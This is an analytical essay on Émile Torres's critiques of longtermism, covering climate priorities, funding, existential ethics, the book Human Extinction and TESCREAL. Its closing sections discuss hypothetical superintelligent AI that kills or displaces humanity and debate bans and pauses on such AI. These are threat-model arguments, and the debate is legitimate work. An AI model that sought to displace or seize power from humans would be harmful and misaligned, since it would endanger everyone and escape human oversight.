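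Balwit replied that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not mean condoning murder. Longtermists can think climate change is horrible and worth fighting without thinking it will end humanity. They mostly give to other causes because climate change already has far more money, which is a strong argument for someone deciding where to give $1,000. By Balwit's figures from 2021, philanthropists spent $5 billion to $9 billion a year on climate change, and governments and businesses spent hundreds of billions, while all longtermist causes together received about $200 million. By Ord's estimates, the risk from AI was a hundred times larger than the risk from climate change, but spending on climate change was at least a thousand times larger than spending on all longtermist causes.

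This argument applies only to extra money, though. Balwit says that longtermists are asking how to do the most good "on the margin", and that nearly all of them want society to spend more on the climate. Greaves and MacAskill made a broader claim in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, that much of what we prioritise today would change if *society* adopted their views. Torres can reasonably ask whether climate spending would survive that change. To answer, Balwit would have to explain how a longtermist government should spend its whole budget, which she doesn't do.

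Torres told Balwit that they had never accused longtermists of not caring about the climate at all. They came close to doing so a year later in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where they wrote that anyone who read the longtermist literature on the subject would come away with a "rosy picture". A reader responded by quoting that literature. "Rosy" does not describe the views of 80,000 Hours or of John Halstead, whom Torres singles out. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, says that climate change could destabilise society and put millions of people into poverty. Halstead calls it one of the most important problems in the world.

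The same reader sided with Torres on one point. MacAskill had guessed that farming would survive even fifteen degrees of warming, because the heat would stay below lethal limits for crops in most regions. But maize and rice lose almost their entire yield at about 30 to 34°C if the heat comes when they flower. That is more than ten degrees below the temperature that kills them, so the plants can survive and still produce almost no grain. Overlooking this is a serious mistake that makes climate change look less dangerous than it is.

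Greaves and MacAskill think people should give much more than they do, so their longtermism doesn't excuse a billionaire who ignores the climate and buys a yacht. But donors can follow the theory and still choose causes that don't threaten their own position. Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, observes that Ord and MacAskill consider only remedies that fit within the present economy, such as cleaner energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions. When MacAskill praises young climate activists, he does so for raising public support for climate pledges. Crary thinks longtermism gets its funding because it is compatible with the existing order. That plausibly explains why some rich people like it, but donating malaria nets is also compatible with the existing order.

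Torres also argues in passing, in *A Harmful Idea*, that rich countries are almost entirely responsible for the rise in extinction risk and unfairly impose that risk on people elsewhere who may want nothing to do with it. Torres had never heard a longtermist address this. The argument deserves an answer, but it also seems to be an excellent reason for rich countries to spend more on reducing existential risk, which is what longtermists want.

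### Money, membership and dissent

In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres says critics had lost the debate before it began because they cannot compete with $46.1 billion in committed funding. That figure covers all of effective altruism and counts pledges and fortunes rather than spending. It included Bankman-Fried's wealth, which vanished when FTX collapsed. Balwit estimated that donors engaged with longtermist ideas had committed about $20 billion. GiveWell recommends several hundred million dollars in grants every year, so effective altruism has not abandoned the poor. Still, $20 billion is an enormous amount for a small branch of moral philosophy.

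It is less clear how much influence the money buys. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* calls the movement "small, well-funded, and stealthily influential". Torres had written in *Aeon* that longtermism was among the most influential ideologies that few people outside elite universities and Silicon Valley had heard of. An employee of Bostrom's institute replied that this claim means very little, because it compares longtermism only with other obscure ideas and leaves out feminism, environmentalism and capitalism.

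Torres's examples in Salon are more substantial. They include a longtermist at the head of the RAND Corporation, a large American policy institute, and reports by the UN secretary-general that longtermists had influenced. Torres also cites the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, a longtermist researcher, which Balwit managed and Bankman-Fried supported with $12 million. Flynn lost the primary with just over 11,000 votes, so Bankman-Fried's support came to nearly $1,100 a vote. Longtermists evidently found it easier to use money to get into institutions than to win over voters, which may be what Torres is worried about.

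The evidence that money silences critics is thinner, because most of it comes from Torres. Torres also gives two accounts of losing the three collaborators, blaming pressure from longtermists in *Current Affairs* but writing in *A Harmful Idea* that the three were afraid of what their colleagues would do. Both may be true, but the collaborators could have been afraid without anyone pressuring them. Torres also reports that Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, criticised an idea in the movement's Facebook group, and that within an hour his post was gone and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had phoned him.

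Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, provide better support because they speak from experience and wanted the field to succeed. In "Democratising Risk" (2021), they argued that research on human extinction had become tied to a "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism that few people share. They wanted researchers to study extinction without those assumptions, and ordinary citizens to have a say in which risks humanity should take. Cremer later wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that some colleagues had feared for their funding. The paper was still published, and effective altruists discussed it at length on their own forum.

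Their argument also exposes a weakness in one of Belfield's replies. He thought it ironic to accuse longtermists of racism when they speak for future generations, who have no vote or voice. But future generations also cannot object to what is said on their behalf, so it matters a good deal who speaks for them. According to a 2020 survey that Torres cites in Salon, 76 per cent of effective altruists were white and 71 per cent were male.

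Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longtermist, granted much of this. He wrote that the field had to start somewhere, and had started in elite British universities and a few American communities, but that it should not stay there. He argued that a group drawn from one background would probably miss important values, and that other people would have little reason to accept its plans. He thought Torres's hostile style was making the problem worse by putting off the people the field needed to attract.

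Crary doesn't think new members would help much. She objects to the method, which she says longtermists share with effective altruists. They try to measure wellbeing from no particular point of view, and she argues that nobody can recognise an injustice that way, because seeing it takes knowledge of the history that produced it. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking like Beckstead's, which treats a country's poverty as a bare fact about its productivity. Her argument is less convincing about engineered pandemics. A historian of colonialism who understood exactly why some countries have so few hospitals would still need some way to compare building hospitals with preventing a disease that could kill everyone, in order to decide how much to spend on prevention.

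## The book Human Extinction and what Torres has argued since

To compare building hospitals with stopping a disease that could kill everyone, we need some idea of how bad it would be if everyone died. Torres (2024) spends more than 500 pages on that question and its history in *Human Extinction*. In the first half, Torres traces how people in the West came to believe that humanity could die out. In the second half, Torres considers whether it would be bad if we did, and gives an answer that is easy to misread.

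### How extinction became thinkable

Torres divides the history into five "existential moods", or widely shared outlooks on whether humanity could disappear and what might cause it. From antiquity until about the 1850s, most people assumed that humanity was indestructible. Then physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the sun would burn out and that humanity was doomed in the very long run. After 1945, and especially after the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s, people realised that they could destroy themselves, and soon. In the 1980s scientists found evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, so a natural disaster could also wipe out humanity without much warning. Around the turn of the millennium, researchers began to worry most about technologies that nobody had built yet.

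Torres's boldest historical claim is that the idea of human extinction dropped out of discussion for some fifteen centuries once Christianity had spread through the Roman world. Before then, some ancient Greek philosophers, such as Xenophanes, thought that humanity perished from time to time, though they expected it to come back. Torres argues that Christian beliefs ruled the idea out. Christians believed that people had immortal souls, so humanity could not cease to exist. They also believed that history would end in resurrection and judgement, which meant that people would be present at the end. And many educated people accepted the Great Chain of Being, a ranking of all creatures in which God had filled every place, so that losing a species would leave a gap in creation. That last belief became hard to maintain after the French naturalist Georges Cuvier showed in the 1790s that mammoths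 had died out. The other beliefs weakened as Europe grew more secular in the nineteenth century.

This explains why medieval Christians thought constantly about the end of the world but hardly ever about human extinction. But it may overstate Christianity's role. The Great Chain of Being owed a lot to Plato and Aristotle, and in 1826, decades before physicists predicted humanity's end, Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel in which a plague leaves one survivor. Torres's moods describe what most people believed, so a few early exceptions don't refute them, though they do make the dates less certain.

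The history also shows that people feared extinction long before anyone multiplied future lives by probabilities. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them.

### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Existential ethics is Torres's name for the study of whether causing human extinction would be right or wrong, and whether extinction would be good or bad if it happened. Its main distinction is between Going Extinct, the process or event of dying out, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, an article for a bioethics journal, Torres (2025) compares this to the difference between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding no longer existing, or can dread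 both.

Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. People who hold a further-loss view think Being Extinct is also bad, because of what would be missing. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them would forbid killing anyone to bring it about.

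Torres illustrates the difference with a graph of how bad a catastrophe becomes as it kills more people. The badness rises until everyone is dead, at which point it levels off for the equivalence theorist, jumps for the further-loss theorist and falls for the pro-extinctionist.

If everyone freely decided not to have children, and humanity faded away over the next 120 years without anybody being harmed, a total utilitarian would think this a disaster. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. If their lives would be happy on the whole, all that happiness would be lost. Killing the eight billion people alive today, and so depriving each of them of a whole lifetime's happiness, would add only one part in 62,500 to the loss. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but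 he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Person-affecting theorists hold that human extinction itself has no victim. Jan Narveson, a person-affecting utilitarian, concluded in the 1960s that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, nobody would have grounds to object to letting humanity die out if doing so imposed nothing on anyone against their will.

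Torres agrees that this ending would not be bad. They call themselves an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", and would think the same of any extinction without suffering or early deaths. They also think such an ending is improbable. It would be hard to achieve, because the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after them. Even David Benatar, a philosopher who wants humanity to die out, worries that their lives might be miserable enough to justify having a few more children, so that the population shrinks gradually. If people chose to stop having children and ended up this miserable, their misery would count against that choice on Torres's view.

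Torres thinks that extinction in a catastrophe would be unimaginably terrible and that we should work to prevent it. They add that it would hurt people in a way other disasters do not, because survivors of an ordinary disaster can tell each other that it isn't the end of the world. This probably explains an apparent contradiction between two articles from the summer of 2025. In the bioethics article, Torres writes that equivalence theorists like themselves see only a difference of degree between a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. The abstract of Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the difference one of kind. Both can be true if the difference in kind lies in what people experience as they die.

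A harder case for Torres is a machine that kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Epicurus held that death cannot harm us, since we are not there to suffer it. An equivalence theorist who agreed would have to say that this extinction was not bad at all, which most of us would find absurd. Torres can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Epicurus's view, which seems the right thing to do anyway.

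### The word "pro-extinctionist"

The Observer called Torres "pro-extinctionist" in a July 2023 profile by Andrew Anthony. Its headline begins, "What if everybody decided not to have children?", and the label presumably comes from Torres's answer to that question. But someone can think a peaceful extinction would not be bad without thinking it would be better than survival. Torres writes in a note to the bioethics article, "I am not a pro-extinctionist", but admits some sympathy with three arguments for the view: that existence is inherently bad, that the world as it happens to be is very bad, and that we are wrecking the planet for other species. Torres is also drawn to some further-loss views, but finds equivalence views closest to correct.

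So the profile got Torres's stated position wrong, but that position may not be stable. Torres thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness, and the article gives two paragraphs of figures on violence, poverty, hunger and disease. Torres also accepts that harm to future people matters, however distant they are. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If a third of them die prematurely, these deaths will total eight billion within about four centuries, as many as if everyone alive were killed today. If those deaths count against human survival, and the happiness of future people never counts in favour of it, then a painless end would be better than survival, and Torres would be a pro-extinctionist after all. To avoid this conclusion, Torres has to accept that the good in a future life can make up for the bad in it, at least enough to make survival no worse than a painless end.

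Longtermists can respond more easily here, because they can say that most future lives will be worth living and that losing them is a real loss. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, challenges the equivalence view in a different way in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. He points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems special because nobody outlives those who die. Some philosophers explain this by the number of happy lives that would never begin, and others by the value of preserving humanity itself, as we might preserve a language or a forest.

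Torres gives the person-affecting answer that a loss requires someone to suffer it. Torres also objects to treating people as interchangeable containers of value, so that more containers always make the world better. This is a decent reply to a total utilitarian, but a much weaker one to someone who wants to preserve humanity for its own sake, not to maximize total value. Torres seems to see some merit in this objection, since one of the further-loss views they find attractive is a kind they call "humanism".

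Philosophers on both sides can use Torres's work on definitions. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are not biological. Under this definition, if machine descendants with that status killed us all and took our place, humanity would not have gone extinct. Greaves and MacAskill could still call this a horrible crime, but two people who both want to "prevent human extinction" may want very different things. In *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what philosophers mean by the word, Finneron-Burns credits Torres with pointing out this ambiguity. The publisher's page for the book quotes praise from Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who called it a comprehensive survey and critique, and from Spencer Weart, a historian of nuclear fear. These are endorsements rather than reviews, though Rees helped to found the Cambridge centre where many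 of the people Torres criticises have worked.

### TESCREAL

Torres broadened the critique while the book was coming out. In 2023, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early libertarian branch of it), singularitarianism (which expects runaway technological change to transform human life), modern cosmism (which looks to the stars), Rationalism (the online movement around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, who says they belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, now uses the acronym for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. An obvious objection is that it treats distinct groups as one. Someone who joined effective altruism to pay for malaria nets may have no interest in mind uploading. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*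 also objects that Torres's main evidence of danger is these groups' fondness for wild thought experiments, and argues that there is nothing sinister in atheists finding purpose in a better world. Torres and Gebru's historical claim is stronger, since the same people often did move between these groups and fund several of them. But this shared history doesn't show what any one member believes, and the label makes it tempting not to check.

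### Two ways for AI to end humanity

In the 2021 essays, Torres treats superintelligence mainly as something longtermists worry about when they should be worrying about the climate. In a contribution to Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres listed nuclear conflict and climate change as the most obvious threats to our survival. This was already a shift in emphasis from the 2017 book, which had treated superintelligent machines as a serious danger.

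The 2025 bioethics article is about what would be bad if an artificial superintelligence killed everyone, but Torres is "quite skeptical" of AI doomers. They dismiss *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how such a catastrophe could unfold, as mostly science fiction. They argue that every added detail makes a story more believable but less probable. That is true of any particular story, but it doesn't show that such a catastrophe is improbable, because there may be many ways to lose control of a superintelligence and the forecast describes only a couple.

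By late 2026 Torres was writing with great urgency about how AI could cause human extinction, but by a different route. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, warns that our species will almost certainly die out if AI companies succeed in building a superintelligence "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview. Torres fears this outcome, in which the AI does what its makers want, more than any other.

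According to Torres, the builders hope to create or become posthumans and let these superior beings run the world. Ordinary humans would then be useless, but would still take up land and energy that the posthumans could use for other things. Some people in the industry say they want humans and posthumans to live side by side, but Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, finds this totally implausible and asks why posthumans would keep us around.

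*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with the investor Peter Thiel hesitating at length when a journalist asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel eventually said yes. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control). *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026), published in December, recounts that Musk had earlier sacked an employee who said we should accept our fate if a worthy machine successor wiped us out. In the same essay, Torres worries that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade governments to give AI systems moral standing, and that this will become an excuse to put human needs second.

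The argument depends heavily on what "aligned" means. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) bases the meaning on Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. If failing to reach a posthuman utopia is a catastrophe, then a machine that avoids catastrophe must deliver the utopia. Torres therefore calls the traditional aims of AI safety research "broadly pro-extinctionist". But a superintelligence could also follow the wishes of people who want to stay as they are, and Torres thinks that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do. Torres's real fear, then, is that a very small group will decide for everyone else. That fear is reasonable whether or not the group wants humanity gone. It is less reasonable to call people pro-extinctionist because we expect their plans to end in extinction. This stretches the word, as Torres rightly complained The Observer had done.

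Torres's expectation that posthumans would displace us is also in some tension with Torres's scepticism about the AI doomers, who likewise argue that a far more capable being would have little reason to leave us the resources we live on. If that is a good argument about posthumans, it is hard to see why it should carry so little weight for an unaligned machine.

### Whether to stop

Torres's first thought about these technologies was that perhaps nobody should develop them. Torres (2026) recalls in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's books horrified them around 2006, then convinced them that nobody could stop technological progress. They embraced the prospect and later worked for Kurzweil as a research assistant. They now reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. In *AI Safety, Explained*, they describe a ban as the most obvious response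 to such dangerous technologies and credit the computer scientist Bill Joy with proposing moratoria on whole fields of research in 2000.

Torres is founding an institute to oppose the TESCREAL ideologies and hopes to win over young progressives newly elected to Congress. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) considers how people might react if a few companies tried to hand the world over to machines. Torres says they personally advocate nothing beyond "debate and persuasion".

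In 2021, Balwit had explained that longtermists rarely tried to halt a technology because they could not do it alone. Torres thinks the real reason is that they want what the technology will bring. If Balwit was right, people with these worries should have started asking for a halt once it looked at all possible, and many of them have. Yudkowsky did so in 2023. In September 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot, as the title of Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, makes plain. (Nobody needs to be a longtermist to want that. It is enough to want to stay alive.)

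Scott Alexander, a well-known Rationalist writer, supports a plan to give scientists the time they need to solve the alignment problem, but he opposes a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI. In an open letter that Torres quotes, he writes that such a ban would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Balwit's remark is therefore out of date about pauses, but it still describes people like Alexander when the halt is meant to be permanent. Torres would have predicted the "childhood" half of Alexander's reason. But someone who cared only about people alive today could share the "early grave" half if they thought that, without such machines, something else would probably kill us.
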